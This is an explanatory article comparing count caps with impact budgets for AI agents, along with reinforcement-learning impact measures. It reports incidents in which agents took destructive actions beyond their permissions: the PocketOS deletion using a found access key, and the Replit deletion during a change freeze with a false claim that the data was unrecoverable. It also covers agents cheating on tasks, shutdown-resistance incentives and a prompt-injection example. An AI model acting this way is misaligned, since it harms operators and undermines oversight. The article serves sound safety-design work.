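# Limiting AI Agents by Number of Actions or by Impact

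## What a limit on an agent consists of

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model chooses its own steps toward a goal and carries them out through software tools. It may search files, send messages, pay bills or change databases. The people who run an agent can limit it with a count cap, which sets how many actions it may take, or an impact cap, which sets how much damage or change its actions may cause. A count cap is easy to build because a program only has to count actions, while an impact cap requires an estimate of harm. The idea of an impact cap dates back at least to 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues) suggested giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact.

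An accident in April 2026 shows why the difference matters. A coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had hit a login problem in a test environment, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete what it took to be the cause. The deletion took nine seconds. The cloud provider later restored the data, but the outage had lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A cap on the number of actions could not have prevented this without also preventing the agent from doing its job.

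### Agents, actions and side effects

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as a system that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the tools it can use, the environment it runs in, and a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around the model. The model produces only text. As *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool, and surrounding software executes the request if the user's permissions allow it. Every limit discussed here depends on this separation, because software outside the model can refuse a request before it is executed.

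Here, an action is one tool call or command that the agent sends to the outside world. Thinking and generating text do not count, so an agent that reasons for ten pages and then runs one database query has taken one action.

Most actions do no lasting harm. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The tools available to agents look more dangerous than the calls agents make. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five classes by how well someone could undo their effects. It places 62% in the lowest class, which covers tools that only read, and 21.5% in the highest, which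 includes any deliberate disclosure to outsiders. These labels are rough drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, his ratings matched the draft in only 75 cases and were higher in 67. Still, both studies suggest that a small share of actions carries most of the potential harm, and a limit on the number of actions counts those the same as any others.

The term "side effect" has two meanings in this literature. Programmers use it for any change that a program makes outside itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) follows that usage and treats every tool call as a side effect. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, use the term only for changes that the agent causes and that its task did not require. In the standard example, from Amodei and colleagues, a robot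 is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, so it knocks over a vase that stands in the way. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but no designer can list everything the robot might break. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) adds that such changes matter because people may want the agent to do other tasks later in the same environment.

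From here on, "side effect" has the narrower meaning. The deletion at PocketOS was a side effect in this sense, but a refund that a shop owes a customer is not, although it costs the shop money. An impact cap in dollars has to count both.

### A customer-service agent

To compare the limits, suppose a shop runs an agent that answers customers' complaints. The agent can read a customer's record, send an email, issue a refund or delete the table that holds all customer records. An action's loss is the amount the shop is still out of pocket after recovering everything it can. The shop might set a count cap of 40 actions, a per-action limit of $100 or an impact budget of $1,000, all invented figures.

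| Action | Loss | Count cap of 40 | Per-action limit of $100 | Impact budget of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | $0 | uses 1 | passes | uses $0 |
| Send an email | $1 | uses 1 | passes | uses $1 |
| Issue a refund | its amount | uses 1 | passes up to $100 | uses its amount |
| Delete the customer table | $200,000 | uses 1 | refused | refused |

### Permissions, per-action limits and budgets

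Three controls are easy to confuse, because commercial products often put them on the same settings page.

A permission determines whether an agent may take a given kind of action. In Anthropic's products, a user can set an action to run always, to need approval or to stay blocked. If the customer-service agent never needs to delete the customer table, the shop should withhold that permission. But the agent does need to issue refunds, and permission to issue them doesn't limit their size or number. Permission to call a tool also doesn't ensure that anyone can undo a mistake made with it, as Waghmare and Sufi point out. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive, but its specification treats these labels as advisory, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026).

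A per-action limit checks the size of each action, regardless of earlier ones. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, the payment company's manual for the cards it issues, gives the example of a card that works only at car-rental agencies and only up to $80 per purchase. The restriction to car rental is a permission, and the $80 is a per-action limit. In the shop, a per-action limit of $100 stops the deletion. It also blocks a $140 refund that a customer is owed, but allows any number of $100 refunds.

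A budget keeps a running total of what the agent's actions use, and the control refuses any action that would take the total past the limit. With a $1,000 budget, the agent can issue ten $100 refunds if it spends nothing else. An eleventh refund has to wait, even if the customer's claim is valid. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) contrasts this with permissions, since a budget denies an action that is allowed in itself when the sum would be too large.

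An action has to pass all of these controls. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for software that runs agents, treats permission, approval and budget as separate conditions, none of which can replace another. An agent without permission to make a payment cannot make it, even if there is money left in the budget and a person has approved it. Cobo, a company that offers cryptocurrency wallets for agents, checks permissions first and then amounts. Its manual gives the example of a $400 transfer that is within the cap on single transactions but fails because earlier transfers have nearly reached the 24-hour limit.

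### Four choices in every budget

Whoever sets a budget has to decide what it measures, in what unit, and within what boundary, and what happens when the agent reaches the limit.

Many agent systems measure the resources an agent consumes. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, tracks tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), tool calls and US dollars. The dollar total includes the price of running the model, so this kind of budget can limit the operator's bill without preventing damage to a database. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that a wrong write or a deletion uses very few tokens but does disproportionate harm. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, therefore lists separate budgets for tool calls, tokens, time and the risk of a change that breaks the operator's rules.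 Harm is harder to measure than resource use because someone has to predict what an action will change and compare that with what would have happened otherwise.

The unit determines which actions the budget treats as equal. If the unit is one action, canceling a draft order and signing a long-term contract use up the same amount of the budget, which is Mohammadi's objection to counting. A dollar budget distinguishes the two, but it requires converting each action to a dollar amount, and that conversion can fail. Cobo converts cryptocurrency amounts at market prices, and when no price is available for a token, it skips the dollar limit and lets the operation proceed. Mohammadi proposes the opposite default, in which the system deducts the largest amount that might apply when it cannot identify an action. Some harms cannot be converted to dollars at all, so he allows several budgets side by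 side, for example one for money and another for lost data.

The boundary is the set of actions, actors and time over which the charges add up. Whoever gives the shop's agent a $1,000 budget has to specify whether it covers one conversation, one day or every running copy of the agent. Stripe can total a person's spending across all of that person's cards, and it carries a card's total over to its replacement. Its daily limits restart at midnight UTC, so a card with a limit of $500 a day could take $500 just before midnight and $500 just after. Cobo prevents this by counting the 24 hours before each operation. When one agent hands work to another, *Concordat* subtracts the helper's allowance from the parent's, so that the two cannot spend the same money twice. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent could enlarge its own budget by handing one out. Some actions can also bypass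 the checkpoint. Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, checks requests that agents send through its own service, but a third party that already has approval to draw on the wallet can do so elsewhere without any check.

When an agent reaches a limit, the simplest response is to refuse. *Concordat* ends the run once any limited amount reaches zero. Cobo's refusal includes the current total and the time when more will become available, so the agent can wait or try a smaller amount. A second response is to ask a person. Cobo holds transfers above a threshold set by the owner for review. Mohammadi would count whatever a person approves against a separate, audited allowance, leaving the ordinary budget unchanged. However, Anthropic notes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and when Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs against their own approval rules,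 the rules required a person's approval about 1.6 times per run. The third response is to have the agent take a safer action. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), the control estimates how bad a step could turn out and compares that with the remaining budget. If the step would use up exactly what remains, the control allows it and then stops the work. If the step would exceed what remains, the control has the agent propose another action and applies the same test to it.

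None of these responses helps if the total is out of date. Stripe warns that its totals can lag behind spending by up to 30 seconds, more than three times as long as the PocketOS deletion took.

### Notation

A few symbols make the comparison exact. Write c(a) for the charge of an action a, and B for the budget. The agent may take its next action aₜ only if

c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₜ) ≤ B.

The shop's count cap and impact budget are the same mechanism with different charges. In the count cap, every action has a charge of 1 and B is 40. In the impact budget, the charge is the loss in dollars and B is $1,000. A per-action limit does not add up charges and requires only that the loss from aₜ be at most $100.

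Research on side effects needs four more symbols, all from reinforcement learning. The state s describes the world at one moment: in the shop, the records, the open complaints and the money paid out so far. In each state the agent takes an action a, and the reward R(s, a) is the number it receives for doing so. Q(s, a) is the best total future reward that the agent can obtain after taking a in s, that is, if it takes a now and makes the best possible choices afterwards:

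Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is an action available there, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Naiff and Goel (2023) use this notation to review impact measures in *Low-impact agency*, with ∅ for the action of doing nothing. Several of those measures compare Q(s, a) with Q(s, ∅).

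Suppose the shop's agent earns a reward of 10 for closing a complaint and nothing for anything else. One complaint is left, and the agent has already read the record it needs. Sending the closing email has a Q of 10. Deleting the customer table has a Q of 10 times γ, because the agent can still send the email one step later. With γ = 0.99, that is 9.9, which is 0.1 lower because of the delay. The $200,000 affects neither value, because the reward has no term for the table. A designer can change the reward so that the agent loses points for impact, or leave the reward alone and use an external budget to block the deletion.

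The shop's agent can go wrong on its own by guessing, as the agent at PocketOS did. A customer can also attack it through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a complaint, such as to issue fifty small refunds instead of one large one. Evaluating a limit means asking how much harm it still allows, how much useful work it blocks, and which of these failures and attacks it stops.

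## Limits that count actions

Count caps differ in what they count. A step limit ends a run after a set number of rounds, each consisting of one reply from the model and the tool calls in it. ReAct, an early method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, stopped after five to seven steps because more steps did not improve its results. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Toolformer, another early design, allowed one tool call per input to prevent useless loops. Other limits apply to a single tool, such as 13 refunds per run. A rate limit applies to a period, such as five calls per minute.

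Token caps and spending caps count what an agent consumes instead of what it does. The forms compare as follows for the shop's customer-service agent, again with invented figures.

| Limit | Example | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 40 rounds | An endless loop | A deletion in the first round |
| Calls per tool | 13 refunds | Repeated use of a risky tool | One very large refund |
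| Calls per minute | 5 calls | A sudden burst | A slow stream of wrong refunds |
| Tokens per run | 200,000 tokens | Long, expensive attempts | Any harm that takes few tokens |
| Spending on the model and cloud services | $20 a day | A surprise bill | Losses that are not on the bill |

Token and spending caps mainly protect the operator from large bills and do little to prevent other losses. Willison (2026) argues in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that services that charge by use should cut customers off at a set monthly amount unless they opt out. A "soft" cap only sends a warning email, which may arrive while the owner is asleep. Google Cloud introduced monthly hard caps on specific services in July 2026, and in September Amazon Web Services announced a limit that pauses a project for the rest of the month. Willison expects most businesses to prefer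 errors to an unexpected bill of more than $10,000, though some may not want their applications to fail because a budget ran out.

### The worst case under a count cap

A cap on the number of actions limits the total loss only if something also limits the loss from each action. Suppose an agent may take at most N actions, and no single action can cause a loss greater than m. Write ℓᵢ for the loss from the i-th action. Then

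ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N ≤ m + m + … + m = N × m.

With a count cap of 40 and a per-action limit of $100, the shop can lose at most $4,000, by issuing 40 wrong refunds of $100 each. This assumes that actions do no more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone.

Without the per-action limit, m is the largest loss that any available action can cause, which here is the $200,000 loss from deleting the customer table. The agent can then delete the table with its first action and stay well within the cap. If it uses its 40 actions on harmless reads, the cap blocks the 41st read, even though that read is harmless too.

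Even with both limits in place, the bound is much higher than normal work requires. Suppose each complaint takes three actions: reading the record, issuing a refund and sending an email. Forty actions then cover 13 complaints, so an agent that does its job properly pays out at most $1,300 in refunds. The shop could bring the worst case down to $1,000 by lowering the cap to 10 actions, but then the agent could handle only three complaints.

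Separate caps for each tool work better than a single cap on all actions. If the agent may call tool j at most Nⱼ times and each call costs at most mⱼ, the worst case is the sum of Nⱼ × mⱼ over all tools. With caps of 13 refunds of up to $100 each and 27 other actions of up to $1 each, the worst case is $1,327, and the agent can still handle 13 complaints. But someone has to judge which tools are dangerous in order to set these caps. A shop could go further and count only harmful events, which would make the count cap similar to an impact cap.

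### What counts as one action

The bound also depends on what counts as one action. An agent with command-line access can write a short script that deletes a thousand files, and a counter of tool calls records one command. The PocketOS deletion also counts as one action.

Let k be the number of separate operations that fit into one action. If the shop's $100 limit applies to each refund, the worst case rises from N × m to N × k × m. A refund tool that accepts a list of 1,000 customers would raise it from $4,000 to $4 million. The original bound still holds if the $100 limit applies to the total of each call, but then the software that checks the call has to calculate that total in advance. This is easy for a list of refunds but often impossible for a script, because its effects depend on conditions when it runs.

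Bundling also makes caps hard to compare across agents. A task that takes three shell commands might take thirty calls through narrower tools, so a cap of ten actions would stop one agent partway through a task that another could finish easily. A tight cap may also encourage agents to combine many operations into one command, which is harder to check.

An operator can respond by giving the agent only tools that handle one item at a time, or by putting the counter where the changes happen, for example in the database, and counting deleted rows instead of commands. Researchers who measure how often agents misbehave face the same problem. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) states that researchers can estimate risk from an agent's logs only if they define an attempt in advance and use that definition throughout.

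### Setting the cap from the risk per step

The N × m bound gives the worst case, but an operator may also want to know how likely any harm is. Bouke gives a formula for the largest number of attempts that keeps the chance of a harmful event, called an "escape", within a tolerance. An escape is an action that takes effect outside the limits the operator has approved, but the mathematics applies to any event that ends the run.

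At each step, let e be the chance that the harmful event happens, provided that the run is still going. Let h be the chance that the run ends at that step for any reason. It may end because the harmful event happens, because the agent finishes the task or gives up safely, or because a monitor shuts it down, so h includes e. For the event to happen at step t, the run must first survive t − 1 steps, which has probability (1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹. Adding up over K steps gives the chance F(K) that the event happens within the cap:

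F(K) = e + e(1 − h) + … + e(1 − h)ᴷ⁻¹ = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ].

Setting this to be at most the tolerance ε and solving for K gives

K_max = ⌊ ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h) ⌋,

where ln is the natural logarithm and the brackets mean rounding down. If ε is at least e/h, no cap is necessary, because the total risk stays within the tolerance however long the run lasts.

For example, suppose each step has a 0.001 chance of harm and a 0.05 chance of ending the run, and the operator accepts a 0.01 chance of harm per run. Then εh/e is 0.5, and ln(0.5)/ln(0.95) is about 13.5, so the cap is 13 steps. At 13 steps the chance of harm is 0.97%, and at 14 it is 1.02%.

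In this example the risk without a cap is e/h, or 2%, so the cap roughly halves it. But the cap also interrupts about half of all runs, since 0.95¹³ is 0.51. If the chances are the same at every step, the probability of finishing the task within K steps follows the same formula as the risk, with the chance of finishing in place of e. A cap therefore reduces harm and completed work in the same proportion, and the operator could get the same result by starting half as many uncapped runs. A count cap does better only if late steps are riskier or less useful than early ones.

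Some evidence suggests that longer runs are riskier. Bouke reviews studies in which research agents attempted more shortcuts as they went through more rounds of feedback. Bouke also examined 22 reported incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which agents exceeded their limits or tried to. In 13 of them the agent carried on where it could have stopped, and six involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its limits. An agent with such a task continues until it gives up, something stops it or it breaks a rule.

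If the chances change from step to step, the formula doesn't apply as it stands, and the operator has to add up the risk step by step. The chances used must be measured under that particular cap, because an agent may behave differently when it has few attempts left.

The cap is also very sensitive to e, the chance of harm per step, which is the hardest number to know. If the chance of the run ending harmlessly stays at 0.049 per step, the cap is 13 steps when e is 0.001, 5 when e is 0.002, and 90 when e is 0.0005. Published tests are little help in choosing between these values. Bouke checked 102 safety evaluations of agents and found none that reported everything needed to estimate the chances. In 79 of them, the researchers did not distinguish a run that used up its budget from one that failed.

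This sensitivity also means that an operator can often gain more by lowering e than by lowering the cap. In Bouke's model, e is the chance that the agent attempts something forbidden multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Withholding permissions reduces the second factor, and halving that factor in the example allows a cap of 90 steps instead of 13, as just described. Making it easier for an agent to stop also helps. In one benchmark Bouke cites, cheating fell from 54% to 9% when researchers let agents abort an impossible task.

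### What a cap costs in finished work

Researchers can measure whether late steps are less useful. Nabi and colleagues did so for token caps in an experiment with 5,835 runs. They had coding agents repair faulty programs and, after each attempt, told the agent only how many hidden tests it had passed. The main comparison used 136 short Python tasks from the HumanEvalFix benchmark and the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

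The researchers also tested whether an agent works better if it knows its budget. Some agents received a sentence stating the budget. Others received a neutral sentence of similar length, which said that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations. This served as a placebo, since adding any sentence to a model's instructions can change its behavior. Each of the five conditions had 544 runs.

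| Condition | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No cap, budget stated | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, neutral sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The cap reduced the share of solved tasks by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut the tokens used per solved task to about a twelfth. Most of the reduction in tokens came from stopping hopeless runs. Without the cap, 136 of the 544 runs continued until they reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and these runs used the great majority of all tokens. Late steps were therefore less useful on average, but some still mattered. Under the cap with no added sentence, all 253 failed runs had hit the cap, and many would presumably have succeeded with another attempt or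 two. In a smaller set of 18 tasks, agents solved 63.0% with a budget for one attempt, 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four.

Telling agents about the cap did not help. Agents that knew their budget had a success rate 2.8 points lower than those that read the neutral sentence, though this could be due to chance (the interval runs from −6.2 to +0.7). Under a tighter cap, the gap was 4.2 points. A running countdown made no difference either. Compared with no added sentence, stating the budget seemed to help by 4.4 points, but the neutral sentence helped by 7.2. Without the neutral sentence as a placebo, the researchers would have credited the budget message with an effect that an unrelated sentence also produces. It is unclear why an unrelated sentence would help, and they tested only one.

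These results come from small repair tasks and from models well below the current frontier. A weaker model in the same experiment solved 11.1% of its runs without a cap and none with a cap. The result on disclosure may not extend to caps on actions, because an agent can easily count its remaining actions but has trouble tracking its tokens, as Nabi and colleagues point out. Larger tasks are also harder to budget for. According to earlier work they cite, token use on the same coding task can vary up to thirtyfold between runs, so a cap that suits a typical run will cut off some that were on course to succeed.

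### Runaway loops and single calls

Agents keep overrunning their budgets in practice. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the public issue trackers of 21 projects that make software for agents, using terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Khan found 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026, and another 47 entries that mostly concern missing controls or requests for new ones. Of all 110 entries, the largest group, with 27, involved agents that kept retrying. Another 22 involved costs that operators could not see properly, and 12 involved software with no spending cap. These groupings are tentative because two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately.

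One user had the largest loss, about $2,150. Khan selected projects partly because they had reported such problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur in many projects but not how common they are. It also leaves out closed products and covers only the operator's costs.

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security company Mandiant, describes a much more expensive loop, which also made the headline of Pogorelec (2026), *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives the details. A financial-services company had an agent that corrected discrepancies in its accounts. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, a formatting tool failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to fix the problem. In under an hour, without anyone having attacked it, the agent made more than 15,000 paid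 calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

A count cap suits this kind of failure. The calls cost about $3.30 each on average, so a cap of 200 calls would have kept the bill to roughly $670. But the agent could write directly to the billing databases, so it might still have disrupted transactions before reaching the cap. Churchill therefore recommends letting such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check would apply.

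An agent can delete a database without running in a loop. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company that offers AI tools for building software, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had ordered a freeze on all changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and got it back, as Vanlightly recounts in a blog post. As at PocketOS, withholding permission to delete the live database would have prevented the deletion, but a workable cap on the number of actions would not have.

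StackGen, a company that sells software for running computer systems, reviewed almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine cases since 2025 in which agents wiped data, deleted databases or destroyed live systems, Channel Dive reports. A count cap helps only when the damage grows with the number of actions, and neither this review nor Khan's catalogue shows whether those failures are more common than other kinds.

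### How well the case for counting holds up

Supporters of count caps can argue that they are easy to implement, are exact, require no model of harm, and give people time to react.

Limits that count actions are easy to build. Khan wrote a 1,180-line library to enforce spending caps and compared it with a four-line counter in Python. With a single agent, the counter never exceeded its cap in 30 runs, the same result as the library. The larger drawback is that a cap can interrupt work, as with the 20 points lost in the experiment on coding agents.

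How exactly a limit holds depends on how the counter works and what it counts. When Khan had several agents spend from one budget at the same time, they exceeded the cap in all 30 runs with a simple counter. Two agents could read the same remaining balance before either had updated it, and both would then spend it. With a counter that locked the balance during each update, the agents never exceeded the cap, so sub-agents can share a cap safely if the programmer handles simultaneous updates correctly.

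Counting actions such as tool calls is more exact than counting tokens or dollars, because it avoids two problems. Nobody knows the price of a model call until it ends, so Khan's library reserves budget before each call, by default four to six times what the call turns out to cost. Some reasoning models also bill for hidden tokens that the usual limit on output length does not cover.

Counting actions requires no model of harm, but choosing a cap to limit harm does. The N × m bound requires a maximum loss per action, and Bouke's formula requires the chance of harm at each step. An operator who knows neither value can still base the cap on how many actions normal work takes. That is a reasonable way to catch loops, but it does not limit the damage from a single action.

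The fourth advantage, time to react, belongs only to rate limits, because an agent with a total cap of 40 actions can use all of them within a minute. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, argues for rate limits in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. OWASP uses "excessive agency" to mean the risk that a system has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. It says that rate limits will not prevent excessive agency but can limit the damage. They reduce the number of undesirable actions in a given period, so monitoring is more likely to discover them before the harm becomes serious.

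OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list, which it says is based on research into thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media, the new edition ranks excessive agency third and "unbounded consumption", which covers runaway use of resources, sixth. OWASP also has a separate list for agents, which, according to a summary by the security company Aikido, recommends rate limits to guard against errors that spread from one agent to others.

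How much a rate limit helps depends on how fast someone responds. If an agent can take r actions per minute, each losing at most m, and a person stops it after T minutes, the loss is at most r × T × m. At five actions a minute and $100 per action, the shop could lose $15,000 in half an hour. That is almost four times the $4,000 it could lose under a total cap of 40 actions, so a rate limit works best alongside a total cap.

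An alarm triggered by actions also allows a faster response than one triggered by spending. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS logs a call within minutes, but the cost appears in billing data a day later. AWS's automatic budget controls can also lag by hours, and a practitioner quoted by InfoQ estimates that someone with a stolen key could run up a $14,000 bill before the controls take effect.

Limits on the number of actions don't help when the first harmful action does all the damage, as happened at PocketOS. Even a limit of one call per minute would have allowed that action, and there was no later harm to prevent.

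## How impact is measured

To block the PocketOS deletion because of its size, a control would have needed an estimate of how much the deletion would change. Reinforcement learning researchers have proposed several formulas for such estimates, called impact measures. Most of these researchers put the formula in the agent's own objective rather than in an external control, so that the agent weighs impact against its task whenever it chooses an action.

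### The penalized objective

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the general form:

U = u − μR.

Here u is the task utility, a score for how well the agent does its job. R is the impact penalty, which grows as the agent changes the world more (it is not the reward R(s, a) defined earlier). The penalty weight μ sets how heavily impact counts against task utility. The agent chooses whatever it expects to give the highest U.

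Armstrong and Levinstein require u to have an upper limit that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty. Otherwise a large enough gain in u could outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact. If every paperclip added 1 to u, an agent would accept a penalty of a million to make two million paperclips.

With an upper limit on u, the penalty acts much like an impact cap. Suppose u runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing has an R of 0. Doing nothing then has a U of at least 0, and any plan with μR above 1 has a U below 0, so the agent never chooses a plan with an impact above 1/μ. In the shop example, suppose closing a complaint has a u of 1, R is measured in dollars lost and μ is 0.001. The cap is then $1,000, the same as the shop's impact budget. Closing the complaint after deleting the customer table has a U of 1 − 200 = −199, so the agent does not delete the table.

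Unlike a cap, a penalty also discourages impact below the limit. Closing a complaint with a $140 refund scores 0.86, and closing it with a $1 apology email scores 0.999. The agent will send the email whenever that is enough to close the complaint, even if the shop owes the customer the money. Under a $1,000 cap, it has no reason to avoid the refund until its total impact nears the cap.

The penalty weight μ is also hard to set. A designer could start with a μ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because the agent might do nothing through a million reductions and then act dangerously after the next one. In an invented example of how this could happen, the agent can do nothing, follow a careful plan with u = 0.4 and R = 10, or follow a drastic plan with u = 1 and R = 20.

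| Penalty weight μ | Do nothing | Careful plan | Drastic plan | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.40 | Nothing |
| 0.045 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.10 | Drastic plan |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Drastic plan |

No value of μ makes the careful plan the best choice, but a cap of 15 on R would allow it and rule out the drastic one. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the penalty weight as a way to express constraints, because a suitable weight can produce the same behavior as a cap, but this example shows that a suitable weight doesn't always exist.

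### Baselines

Calculating R requires a baseline to compare the world with and a measure of how far the world deviates from that baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates these two choices and shows that either one alone can give an agent bad incentives.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began. It works if only the agent changes anything. In one paper's example, a conveyor belt in a restaurant carries a dish of sushi toward a customer, who will eat it. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. Once the customer has eaten, the world differs from the starting state, and the agent loses points for a change it did not cause. It can avoid the loss by taking the dish off the belt. Stopping other people's changes to keep its own penalty low is called interference.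 In the shop, an agent with this baseline would have a reason to stop a colleague from updating customer records.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* turns this into a formal test. When the task reward is removed and only the impact term remains, the default course of action, such as doing nothing, should score best. If some other behavior scores better, the impact term rewards interference.

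Another baseline is a world in which the agent never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which someone switched the AI on with the world in which it stayed off. They suggest sending the start signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failure, so that the second world has a nonzero probability. Later work mostly uses a simpler version, in which the agent is present but does nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering.

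Under this baseline, an agent can score higher by undoing a useful result, which is called offsetting. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on the belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent takes it off, which earns 50 points. A run lasts 20 steps. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step in which the vase's condition differs from the baseline, and the baseline vase breaks at step 5. An agent that rescues the vase and then stands still loses 16 points, because its vase is whole from step 5 to step 20 while the baseline vase is broken, and it ends with 34. An agent that collects the reward and puts the vase back, so that it breaks at step 8, loses only 3 points and ends with 47.

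*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline called stepwise inaction, which removes this incentive. The agent compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything it has done before. It receives one penalty for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward. After that, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back on the belt would count as a new change.

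| Baseline | The world is compared with | Interference in the sushi example | Offsetting in the vase example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as the agent found it | Yes | No |
| Inaction from the start | The world if the agent had never acted | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | No | No |

Stepwise inaction seems to be the best of these, but some offsetting is desirable. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the agent leaves the door open. Its owner would want it to close the door, which would undo its own earlier action. Stepwise inaction penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the wind would break the vase if the agent did nothing after that. Once the door is open,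 the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

Krakovna and colleagues, who gave that example, therefore prefer to compare the agent's effects with inaction from the start. To prevent the bad kind of offsetting, they propose rewarding the agent for every step in which the result of its task remains in place, so that putting the vase back on the belt would lose it reward. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to protect the result may also outweigh the penalty for harm. Many tasks have no clear end point. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down. Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting an unsolved problem. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise that compares the agent's plan with inaction over a limited period. The agent would then close doors it had just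 opened, but it would not reverse old changes that people have since come to rely on.

Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. A better default would be to follow the road, but designers would need a different default for every kind of task. This is usually less of a problem for an agent that works through tool calls, since a call it does not send changes nothing, but stopping halfway through moving a database can be worse than finishing.

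Chance makes the comparison even harder. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. According to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. This requires knowing what would have happened on that occasion, which a simulator can calculate but an agent in the real world generally cannot.

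Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities instead, because any small action can change later events unpredictably. In their example, an AI serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter's changed mood decides a close election. They want this to count as low impact because the AI could not have foreseen it. Lindner and colleagues also favor probabilities, since comparing against one exact course of events would penalize nearly every action in a chaotic world. But averaging over possible events loses the distinction between the 10% and the 90%.

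### Measures of deviation

Once there is a baseline, the designer needs a way to express the difference from it as a number. Every action moves atoms, so counting physical changes is not useful. Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is

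R = max over V of |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|,

where V is a possible combination of values and P is the AI's estimate of its probability with the AI switched on or off. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing many of these quantities.

The choice of quantities still matters. Naiff and Goel describe an argument in which an AI's actions slightly disturb the Earth's balance, which shifts the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, this impact would be far larger than that of killing every human. The next three measures avoid describing the world in such detail and are based instead on what the agent could still do in it.

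**Relative reachability** is the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose. Write reach(x, y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

reach(x, y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

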